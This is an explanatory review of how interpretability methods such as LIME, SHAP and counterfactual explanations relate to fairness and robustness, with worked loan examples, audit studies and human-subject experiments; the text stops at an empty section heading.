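# Interpretability and its links to fairness, robustness and other ethical properties of machine-learning models

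## What do interpretability, fairness and robustness mean, and why are they expected to go together?

A machine-learning model is a rule, learned by a computer from examples, for turning inputs into outputs. Banks use these models to score loan applicants, courts to estimate the risk that a released defendant will offend again, and hospitals to help with diagnosis. People want the models to be accurate, but also interpretable, fair and robust. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain what a system does in terms a person can understand. Fairness, in this literature, mostly means that a model does not disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. A robust model keeps performing well when its inputs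 vary, by accident or through tampering. Researchers have long expected interpretability to help with both fairness and robustness, since a person who can follow how a model works should be able to spot where it goes wrong.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A lender could use a very small model that gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of annual income, subtracts 10 points for every payment they missed in the last two years, and approves anyone with 80 points or more. Someone who earns £30,000 and has missed one payment would score 50, so the lender would refuse them. This model is interpretable because a person can follow how it reaches each output without further explanation.

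Suppose the lender replaces the points table with a thousand decision trees that vote, or buys scores from a company that keeps its formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts both as black boxes. To give reasons for a refusal, the lender now needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. Rudin distinguishes sharply between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, because an explanation of a black box can only approximate it. If the explanation matched the black box everywhere, the lender could use the explanation instead. The literature often blurs this distinction. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models, and vice versa.

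A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a points table, fitted to imitate the black box as a post-hoc explanation. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. At 90% fidelity, it wrongly predicts the black box's decision for one applicant in ten. Even a surrogate that matches nearly every decision may use different features, such as postcode where the black box uses income.

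Feature attributions give each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), takes these numbers from a linear formula fitted around a single case. To explain why an applicant was refused, it generates many altered versions of the applicant, runs each through the black box, and fits the formula to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the real applicant. It limits the number of features so that the formula is short enough to read. For text, LIME makes the altered versions by deleting words, and for photographs, by greying out patches. The formula holds only for cases close to that applicant, and the black box may behave quite differently for a high earner.

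*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average output, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. Suppose the black box gives applicants 75 points on average and gives this one 50. If income is revealed first, the expected score drops by 15 points to 60, and the missed payment then lowers it by 10 to 50. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by only 2 points to 73, and income lowers it by the remaining 23. SHAP averages over all orders, so income gets −19 and the missed payment −6, and the contributions add up exactly to the applicant's score (75 − 19 − 6 = 50).

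In the original points table, each feature's contribution is its weight times its value minus the average, provided the features vary independently. If applicants earn £40,000 on average and average half a missed payment, income contributes 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 and the missed payment contributes −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5. Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions of this kind that meet three conditions: they sum to the output, they are zero for an absent feature, and they never fall for a feature whose effect has grown. The proof doesn't specify how to estimate the expected outputs, and a common shortcut is to assume that the features are independent. Lending data often violate this assumption because income, postcode and race tend to be correlated.

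For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel to find the pixels where a small change would move the score most. In the loan example, this is like asking how many points one more pound of income would add. Rudin objects that such a map shows which pixels are relevant but not what the network does with them. She gives the example of a photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

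Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for a decision to change. An applicant can use one without understanding the model. In their example, the bank would have offered the loan had the applicant earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. Under the points table above, that income would also have secured the loan, as would an income of £40,000 with no missed payment. Their method searches for the input closest to the real one that gets the desired output, measuring closeness in a way that favours changing few features. A counterfactual that an applicant can realistically act on provides recourse, a route to a better decision next time.

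### Fairness in numbers and in law

Statistical definitions of fairness compare groups. The tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* sorts these definitions into families based on independence, misclassification rates and calibration. The table below adapts a worked example from a University of Toronto lecture to loan decisions, with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 48 | 40 |
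| Approved, defaults | 12 | 10 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 4 | 5 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 36 | 45 |

The lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so the demographic parity gap, the difference in the rate of favourable decisions, is 10 percentage points. Equal error rates would require the lender to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups, but it refuses 8% of the good payers in group A (4 of 52) and 11% in group B (5 of 45), and it approves 25% of the would-be defaulters in group A (12 of 48) and 18% in group B (10 of 55). Calibration means that people who receive the same output have the same rate of outcomes in every group. The lender meets this criterion because, in both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay and 10% of refused applicants would have repaid.

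Better engineering cannot remove this conflict between fairness definitions, because it is mathematical, and no explanation method can decide which definition should take priority. If 80% of a lender's approved applicants repay in each group, the lender approves one defaulter for every four good payers. If it also approves the same share of good payers in both groups, the group with a higher share of good payers has more approved defaulters relative to its size, but fewer defaulters overall. A defaulter in that group is therefore more likely to be approved, so the error rates differ. *Intro to Fairness + Bias in Classification* (Aameri and Allin, 2020) describes the same conflict in the dispute over COMPAS, a US recidivism score, where critics pointed to unequal false positives and the maker pointed to calibration.

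American discrimination law uses different concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, usually on purpose, as when an employer gives a hiring test only to certain minority applicants. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more, as when an employer tests everyone and the results screen out minority applicants disproportionately. Both examples come from SHRM's guide for employers, *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*

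A lender can disadvantage one racial group without ever recording race, because permitted features can serve as proxies for it. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes redlining, in which US banks restricted mortgages in certain neighbourhoods. The banks cited risk, but the effect was to discriminate against Black communities. Deleting the protected attribute from the data therefore achieves little. *Classification*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which correlated only slightly with being female. A whole browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they can predict gender well. A model trained without the protected attribute can infer it from the other features and learn essentially the same function as a model trained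 with it.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a brief from an advocacy coalition, argues that rules against disparate treatment fit AI badly because few developers set out to discriminate, and because trade secrecy and complexity make it very hard to discover when a system treats people differently. Computing a parity gap requires only a list of decisions and the applicants' groups. Interpretability looks most useful for detecting disparate treatment, since finding out whether a model uses race, or a proxy for it, seems to require examining how the model works.

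### Two ways for a model to be fragile

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created one by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its outputs, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the snowy patches, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The result is encouraging, but snow in a photograph is easier to recognise as a flaw than a postcode that stands in for race, which looks like ordinary financial data.

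An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its output correct under such changes. Wachter and colleagues point out that adversarial examples are mathematically close to counterfactual explanations, because both come from a search for the smallest change that flips the output. The standard attacks spread tiny changes over many pixels, often producing an image unlike any real photograph, whereas a useful counterfactual changes a few features and describes an applicant who could exist. This similarity gives some reason to expect that work on explanations and work on robustness will inform each other. It also means that a method for explaining a model can be used, with small adjustments, to fool it.

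### The original hope and its critics

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave the clearest early statement of this expectation. Developers can measure accuracy, but they cannot list every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory, or every situation in which a car might fail. In such cases, they wrote, interpretability is a popular fallback, because if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound. They traced the need for interpretability to "incompleteness" in how developers formalise a problem, which they distinguished from uncertainty. Developers cannot quantify a bias that nobody has thought of in the way that an engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position.

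Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is narrower than later accounts suggest. They accept that where researchers have formalised fairness or privacy, rigorous work has gone ahead without interpretability, leaving explanations for the problems that the metrics miss. They also suggest that detecting bias may require a global understanding of a model's general patterns, while a rejected applicant needs local reasons for one decision. LIME, SHAP values and counterfactuals are primarily local. Ribeiro and colleagues tried to give a global view by selecting a varied set of individual explanations for people to read together, but readers still have to infer the general pattern from a few cases.

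Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned whether "interpretability" refers to one thing. He found authors invoking it for trust, for discovering causes, for transfer to new conditions, for informing human decision-makers, and for fair and ethical decisions. A method that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another. For example, seeing similar past cases may help a doctor without showing whether the model disadvantages women. Lipton also doubted that simple model types are inherently interpretable, since a linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up with plausible but misleading ones. Later authors called this fairwashing when the explanation makes an unfair model look fair.

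The hope spread anyway. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), a paper about uncertainty in LIME, cites Doshi-Velez and Kim in its opening lines for the idea that explanations can help determine whether a model is fair. To see what such statements amounted to, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, searched the literature as of September 2022, narrowed 1,003 records to 122 articles, and followed citations to reach 175. They sorted the assertions into seven claims and set objections against each:

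1. *Explanations help achieve fairness in general.* A fully transparent model can still be unfair, and outcome statistics can establish some kinds of fairness with no explanation at all.
2. *They let people report on formal fairness.* A low attribution for race does not establish demographic parity, because proxies can carry the same information.
3. *They let people analyse the sources of unfairness.* Any such analysis presupposes a definition of unfairness, which authors often leave unstated.
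4. *They let people reduce unfairness.* Suppressing a protected attribute can backfire where, say, a test score predicts college success differently in different groups.
5. *They inform human judgements of fairness.* A company can choose the explanation that reveals least.
6. *They improve perceptions of fairness.* People tend to judge an unfavourable decision unfair whatever the explanation, and a good impression of an unfair system is no benefit.
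7. *They let people put their own notions of fairness into practice.* LIME and SHAP show at most whether a system uses a protected attribute, which is an unreliable guide to whether its outcomes are fair.

Deck and colleagues make three general complaints about the claims they survey. Many are vague, and some even say that explainability can "guarantee" fairness without specifying which kind or for whom. Many lack a normative basis, with authors treating any reliance on race or sex as unfair without arguing for it, though using such information sometimes improves outcomes for the disadvantaged group. Others overstate what the methods can do. Because the survey classifies what researchers asserted, it is better evidence about the quality of their arguments than about the performance of any one method, and its cut-off excludes nearly all work on current language models. Deck and colleagues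 ask future authors to name the explanation method, the kind of fairness, the mechanism that connects them, and the people who benefit.

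## Can an explanation show that a model discriminates?

A lender that wants to know whether its model discriminates by race could run SHAP and check the value assigned to race. That value measures something narrower than discrimination, and what it measures depends on a technical choice inside SHAP that is easy to miss. A made-up lender whose model uses only two features shows both problems.

### Two SHAP values for the same decision

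Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant from postcode 1 and refuses everyone else. Groups A and B are equal in size, and 80% of group A live in postcode 1, compared with 30% of group B. The model therefore approves 80% of A and 30% of B, a demographic parity gap of 50 percentage points. It receives each applicant's group as an input but doesn't use it.

If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 0.55 and the output for an approved member of group A is 1. SHAP divides the difference of 0.45 between group and postcode, averaging over both orders as before. At each step, it has to fill in whatever is still hidden. It can draw the missing feature from all applicants, which breaks the link between group and postcode, or only from applicants who share the feature already revealed, which keeps the link.

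| | Link broken | Link kept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing revealed | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expected output, only group A revealed | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Expected output, only postcode 1 revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, both revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Change from group, revealed first or second | 0 or 0 | 0.25 or 0 |
| Change from postcode, revealed first or second | 0.45 or 0.45 | 0.45 or 0.20 |
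| **SHAP value of group** | **0** | **0.125** |
| **SHAP value of postcode** | **0.45** | **0.325** |

The two columns diverge in the second row, where SHAP fixes her group as A. With the link broken, it still draws her postcode from all applicants, 55% of whom live in postcode 1. With the link kept, it draws her postcode only from applicants in group A, 80% of whom live there.

Both answers are correct, but to different questions. The zero means that changing the group field alone would not change her result. The 0.125 means that knowing her group helps to predict her result. An auditor who saw only the zero might clear a lender with a 50-point gap in approval rates, and one who saw only the 0.125 might wrongly conclude that the model uses the group field. To find the gap, the auditor has to compare approval rates by group. If the lender deleted the group field, every decision would stay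 the same, and SHAP would no longer report a value for group.

A large value for a protected attribute can mislead in the other direction. Suppose men and women earn the same, but the lender's records understate every woman's income by £10,000. Under the earlier points table, with 2 points per £1,000, each woman loses 20 points to a recording error. A model that adds 20 points for women puts this right, and people with equal incomes get equal scores. If half the applicants are women, SHAP gives sex +10 for every woman and −10 for every man, so sex looks like an important driver of the score. Yet removing it would bring the 20-point disadvantage back. (The correction might still count as disparate treatment in American law.)

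### Splitting the gap instead of the score

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) applies Shapley values to the gap between two groups' average outputs. A person's SHAP values add up to the model's output for that person minus the average output. Each feature's share of the gap is therefore the difference between the two groups' average SHAP values for that feature, and the shares add up to the whole gap.

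In the postcode example, when SHAP breaks the link between postcode and group, postcode's SHAP value averages 0.25 in group A and −0.25 in group B, so postcode accounts for all 50 points of the gap. When SHAP keeps the link, group membership has a value of 0.125 for everyone in A and −0.125 for everyone in B, so group and postcode account for 25 points each. The choice of version changes the split but not the total. Begley and colleagues consider the version that keeps the link more natural, but use the other because it is more common.

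They tried the method on Adult, a census dataset on which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then retrained the model with a penalty on any influence of sex. The SHAP value for sex fell to zero, correctly, because the new model no longer used it. But the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of test cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because marital status and family relationship now served as proxies for sex. A developer could use this retraining to hide a bias, or could hide one unintentionally while removing sex in good faith. The features' shares of the gap still add up to 0.184, so anyone who looks at the total can see it.

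The same experiments include a real case similar to the income correction. When Begley and colleagues trained an adjustment that reduced the gap, the adjusted model used sex and family relationship to almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features. An auditor who treated any use of sex as a fault would have preferred the original model, even though its gap was larger.

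This kind of split is easiest to judge when the right answer is known. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in the SHAP documentation, applies it to simulated loan applicants, with men and women equally likely to default. When the simulation understates women's incomes, women's predicted risk rises, and the split correctly attributes the gap to reported income. When the simulation instead omits some of the women's defaults, no gap appears, because none of the features carries information about sex. The tutorial then adds a feature that does carry such information, a score for purchases from "brand X". The model uses this score to reproduce the error in the default records, and the split attributes the resulting gap to the brand X score, even though that score is accurate.

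The split is most useful when two errors cancel out. If the simulation under-records both women's defaults and their job histories, the overall gap disappears, and a lender who compared only average scores would find nothing wrong. The split shows the two opposing biases that the average hides. Women who do not buy from brand X still get worse credit scores than they should.

The split doesn't necessarily identify discrimination. As the SHAP tutorial acknowledges, the result would look the same whether women really earned less or the records understated their pay, but the two cases call for quite different remedies. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of these methods, adds that dividing a gap among features ignores any causal relations between them. If discrimination by employers lowers women's pay, the split assigns the gap to income without tracing the lower income back to that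 discrimination.

More recent work has improved the statistics without removing this limit. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses Shapley values both to define a gap between groups and to explain it, with significance tests for the gap and for the features behind it. On the same census data, it traces the gender gap to age, hours worked and marital status. The test does not distinguish between hours worked, which many people would accept as a fair reason for a difference in predicted income, and marital status, which they would reject.

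### Looking for a flaw that nobody suspects

The original case for interpretability was that it could reveal biases nobody had thought of, whereas an auditor who asks about sex already knows what to look for. It is harder to test whether explanations reveal unknown biases, because nobody knows which biases a real model has. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted flaws in the models themselves so that they would know what the explanations should reveal.

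They started with hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. They added one of three signals (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to every training image of one class. A model trained on the altered hand X-rays could learn, for example, that a tag means "pre-puberty". They tested for this by adding the tag to images that the model had put in other classes and counting how often it switched to "pre-puberty". They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

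They then tested three types of explanation:

- *Feature attribution.* They used four kinds of saliency map.
- *Concept activation.* A method called TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user defines in advance, such as a clinical sign or the tag itself.
- *Training-point ranking.* This method lists the training images that most influenced an output.

When the auditor knew about the tag and examined tagged images, the methods mostly detected it. On hand X-rays, the spurious model's saliency maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. The background blur was much harder to find, even for an auditor who knew about it.

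An auditor who doesn't know about the tag will probably look at ordinary images and test ordinary clinical concepts. In that situation, TCAV's rankings for the spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the saliency maps weren't useful for detecting the problem either, though their numbers are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods on hand X-rays, the maps from the two models were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39), but an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison.

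Arguably the worse result is that saliency maps often gave false alarms, highlighting the tag even when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the ideal tag-only map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag would therefore have given a practitioner no good reason to blame the model. TCAV did not show this problem.

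The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who were not warned gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 out of 5 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations, which suggests some doubt but not rejection. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. The students in the wolf and husky experiment had an easier task because the snow was clearly visible.

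Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain the evidence even when people can't see it. They criticised the similarity measures because, in a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on Adebayo and colleagues' test for known signals, where a perfect explanation scored 1.000. They proposed replacing the human auditor with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model.

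For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. With heatmaps, it reached 72% to 83% on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other. It beat chance even when the images lacked the planted signal and came from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing odd in the heatmap.

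This is good evidence that the information exists, at least for simple images, but weaker evidence that an auditor could use it. The researchers trained the classifier on models they had already sorted into spurious and clean, and tested it on the same kind of flaw. A lender who suspects nothing has no such collection of models. To build one, the lender would need to know which proxy to look for, and could then test for that proxy directly.

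### Less accurate explanations for some groups

Even an auditor who knows what to look for may rely on explanations that are more accurate for one group than another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this accuracy, called fidelity, separately for each group. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a much simpler model based on a weighted sum) on each of four datasets, which covered income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. They then explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate model.

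The largest gaps in fidelity appeared when LIME explained the neural networks. On the bar exam data, its fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, its fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The differences were only 2.4 points between racial groups on the reoffending data and 1.4 points between the sexes on the intensive care data. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the large gaps.

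Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that these errors can hide discrimination even when nobody intends to deceive. A surrogate's parity gap differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting wrongful approvals as positive and wrongful refusals as negative. The lender described earlier approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. A surrogate that copies every decision in group A but wrongly approves ten people in group B has 95% fidelity overall and shows no gap. If it instead wrongly approves five people in group B and wrongly refuses five others, it shows the true gap of 10 points. Fidelity alone can't distinguish these cases because it is the same in both, overall and within each group.

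SHAP showed no fidelity gap in this study when it used all the features, but this is limited reassurance because SHAP values add up to the output by construction, even when they credit the wrong features. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used a test that can detect such errors. They kept an explanation's five top-ranked features fixed, made small random changes to all the others, and measured how much the output changed. A large change means the explanation missed something important. They also measured whether explanations stayed the same for similar inputs and across repeated runs, and how many features each one used.

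Dai and colleagues found a significant difference between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%), across six methods, three datasets and two types of model. Chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold, so the effect looks real, though inconsistent. SHAP was among the worst methods here, with differences in 30% of its comparisons, compared with 11% for LIME. The two papers use "fidelity" for different things, so their findings about SHAP don't really conflict. Eleven of the 30 differences concerned the number of features in the explanation. Dai and colleagues note that this need not be a defect, because a model may really use more features for one group.

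Making a model fairer seems to reduce the gaps between groups in how faithful its explanations are, though not reliably. When Balagopalan and colleagues retrained the bar exam network to reduce its parity gap, the difference in a decision-tree surrogate's fidelity between racial groups fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. By a second measure, based on how the models rank people, a gap of 7 points remained. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) used synthetic data to separate possible causes of LIME's gaps. The gaps were much larger when a group's features had shifted between training and testing, or when the relation between features and outcomes had changed, than when the group was only small. Collecting more records from a minority may therefore not be enough to close the gaps.

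Similar differences appear in explanations of language models. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on GPT-2 and four BERT-family models, which are small by current standards. Some tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". All six methods could produce significant gender differences in how accurate, stable or complex the explanations were. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data, so the researchers attributed them mainly to the explanation methods.

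The evidence is weaker for explanations that newer language models write of their own decisions. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet, to justify the same decision about people who differed only in a demographic cue such as a name. The paired explanations differed by 30 words on average, and the differences were highly significant on all eight of the study's measures. But the main test is whether the absolute difference between two texts is above zero, which is true of almost any two texts. A fairer baseline would be the difference between explanations for two names from the same group. Without that baseline, the test doesn't establish that any group gets worse explanations.

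Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and proposed a single definition to cover these problems. Take people who are identical in every feature relevant to the task, leaving out the protected attribute and its proxies. Explanations are fair if their distribution among these people is the same in every group. Popoola and Sheppard add five requirements:

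1. Similar people get similar explanations.
2. Changing only a person's group does not change their explanation.
3. The overall distribution of explanations is the same across groups.
4. Acting on an explanation costs no group more than another.
5. Every group can understand and use the explanations it gets.

They say no existing metric measures the fifth. The definition is useful because it requires an auditor to state which features are relevant, but the result then depends mostly on that choice. If the auditor in the postcode example accepts postcode as relevant, link-broken SHAP passes, because everyone in postcode 1 gets 0 for group and 0.45 for postcode. Link-kept SHAP fails on the same model, because an approved member of A gets 0.125 for group and an approved member of B gets −0.125. If the auditor treats postcode as a proxy instead, both versions fail.

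Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can certify that its explanations are fair. Their proof sketch relies on a model built to behave well under audit, so it concerns deception. Their second reason, which also applies to honest lenders, is that the definition compares the same person as a member of each group, but the data record each person in only one. An auditor therefore has to make assumptions about causes, such as whether an applicant from group A would still live in postcode 1 if she belonged to group B.

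## Do people judge and decide more fairly when they see explanations?

An accurate explanation does little good if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it. In several experiments, people saw a biased model with different explanations or with none. The experiments measure whether people notice the bias, whether they call the model fair, and whether their own decisions treat groups more equally. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but the same explanation can improve one and worsen another.

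### Noticing bias and calling a model fair

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American crowd workers to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The model used race, age, type of charge and criminal record. Half the workers saw a model trained on the original court data, and half saw one trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce the influence of race. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7, and saw one of four styles of explanation throughout:

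- *Influence.* Plus and minus signs showed how much weight the model gave each feature.
- *Demographic.* For every category, such as an age band, the explanation gave the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- *Sensitivity.* This was a counterfactual explanation that varied one feature at a time.
- *Case-based.* The explanation gave the share of earlier defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome, or described the most similar defendant.

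Workers rated the original model as less fair than the adjusted one, and gave lower ratings to cases in which a different race would have reversed the prediction. Sensitivity-style explanations showed this most openly, for example by stating that a Black defendant would have received the opposite prediction had he been white. These explanations lowered the ratings of workers who already thought it unfair to use race, but not those of the third who thought it fair or had no view.

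The result about prior views is tentative. The sensitivity style was significantly better at exposing the original model's flaw only when the researchers included workers' opinions in the analysis. Every worker also saw an explanation, so the experiment compares styles but cannot show whether any of them is better than no explanation.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, did include people who saw no explanation. Their 350 participants were shown a model's predictions while judging whether applicants for small online loans would repay on time. The loan records were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women repaid on time. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, which their model used as an input. The others saw the applicant's university instead, and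 their model used that, with women's colleges acting as a proxy for gender. In every batch of ten applicants, the model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. About 60% of participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution to the prediction.

When the profile included gender, the chart helped people notice the bias. Their agreement that the model was fair across genders fell by 0.89 points on a five-point scale, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. When the profile included the university instead, the chart made no significant difference to either measure. Most participants evidently did not connect the bar for "university" with gender.

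People may also rate two models differently when their outputs are identical. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 lay people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. They trained one model on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance". Both models gave the same recommendations for the 14 biographies in the experiment. LIME highlighted the job words for one group and the gendered words for another, while a third group saw no highlighting.

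On a five-point scale, participants gave the model with job words an average fairness rating of 3.53 and the model with gendered words 2.54. Both models made the same mistakes about the same people, so the ratings reflected which words participants saw and had little to do with how the model treated men and women.

### Do the decisions become fairer?

In the loan experiment, the charts made people's decisions less equal between men and women. The rate at which participants predicted that women would repay fell by 13 percentage points when the profile showed gender and by 7 when it showed the university. The rate for men did not change significantly in either case. Participants who saw gender in the chart were more likely both to call the model unfair and to go along with its bias. With or without charts, people's decisions were still more equal than the model's, but the charts reduced this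 advantage.

Goyal and colleagues also found that the charts made predictions 2 to 4 points more accurate. This is partly a result of the design. The researchers had built a gender difference into the repayment outcomes, so a participant who followed a model biased against women would often be right. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which does not account for this difference. Someone who cared only about error rates might judge the results more favorably, although women also received more of the refusals given to people who would have repaid.

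In the biography experiment, the effect on decisions depended on which words LIME highlighted. The model was wrong about six of the 14 people, always in line with a stereotype. It labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. Without highlighting, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words cut this gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job words widened it.

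The smaller gap did not come from better judgement. People who saw gendered words overrode the model more often, by 4.5 percentage points compared with those who saw job words, according to Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the study. But the ratio of helpful overrides to harmful ones was no better than without highlighting. Accuracy stayed between 57% and 59% in all three groups, with no significant difference, even though participants earned a bonus for each right answer. They rescued some women professors and demoted some men who really were professors. (Several of these shifts were only marginally significant.)

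Across the two groups that saw highlighting, those who thought the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. Schoeffer and colleagues found no link between these fairness ratings and people's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Moving errors from one group to another can still be worthwhile if one group bears too many of them. However, where a model uses sex to correct an error in the records, as in the earlier example of understated incomes, people who saw "sex" highlighted might override the correction, which could do harm.

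### Irrelevant detail

The explanations in these experiments at least described how the models worked. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested explanations containing accurate information that is useless for judging fairness. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time on records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, while a model that predicted a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

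Participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- *Baseline (28 people).* They saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system.
- *Model (27 people).* They also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- *Everything (28 people).* They saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate's grades and other features with those of other candidates, and short profiles of three similar people with their real exam results.

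All of this information was correct, but it hid how the model worked. The charts covered every feature in the data, which implied that the model used them all, when it used only race and gender. The similar candidates appeared with their real results instead of the model's predictions. Many Black men had actually passed, so the pattern was harder to see.

The Everything group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They were more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. Their average trust score was 25.3, against 16.8 in the Baseline group, and they were more satisfied with the explanation than either other group. In written comments, 12 of the 28 Baseline participants reported a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. One participant in the experiment wrote that the model "has no racial or gender bias". Only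 three people in the experiment partly identified what drove the predictions, and nobody fully did.

The evidence on fairness ratings is weaker. Ratings differed significantly between groups on the question about race, averaging 3.9 out of 7 in the Baseline group and 4.8 in each of the others (p = 0.035), but not on the questions about gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics. The difference on race would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four questions. The study had 83 participants in total, so a few people answering differently could have changed the proportions in the written comments.

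The differences in agreement and trust are more convincing, but they come from one deliberately extreme model. The experiment also doesn't show which extra detail mattered, because the Everything group received both the feature charts and the similar candidates. Correll and colleagues tested explanations that left out the most useful facts, so their results don't show that a chart with large bars for race and gender would have misled people in the same way.

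### Why people go along with a biased model

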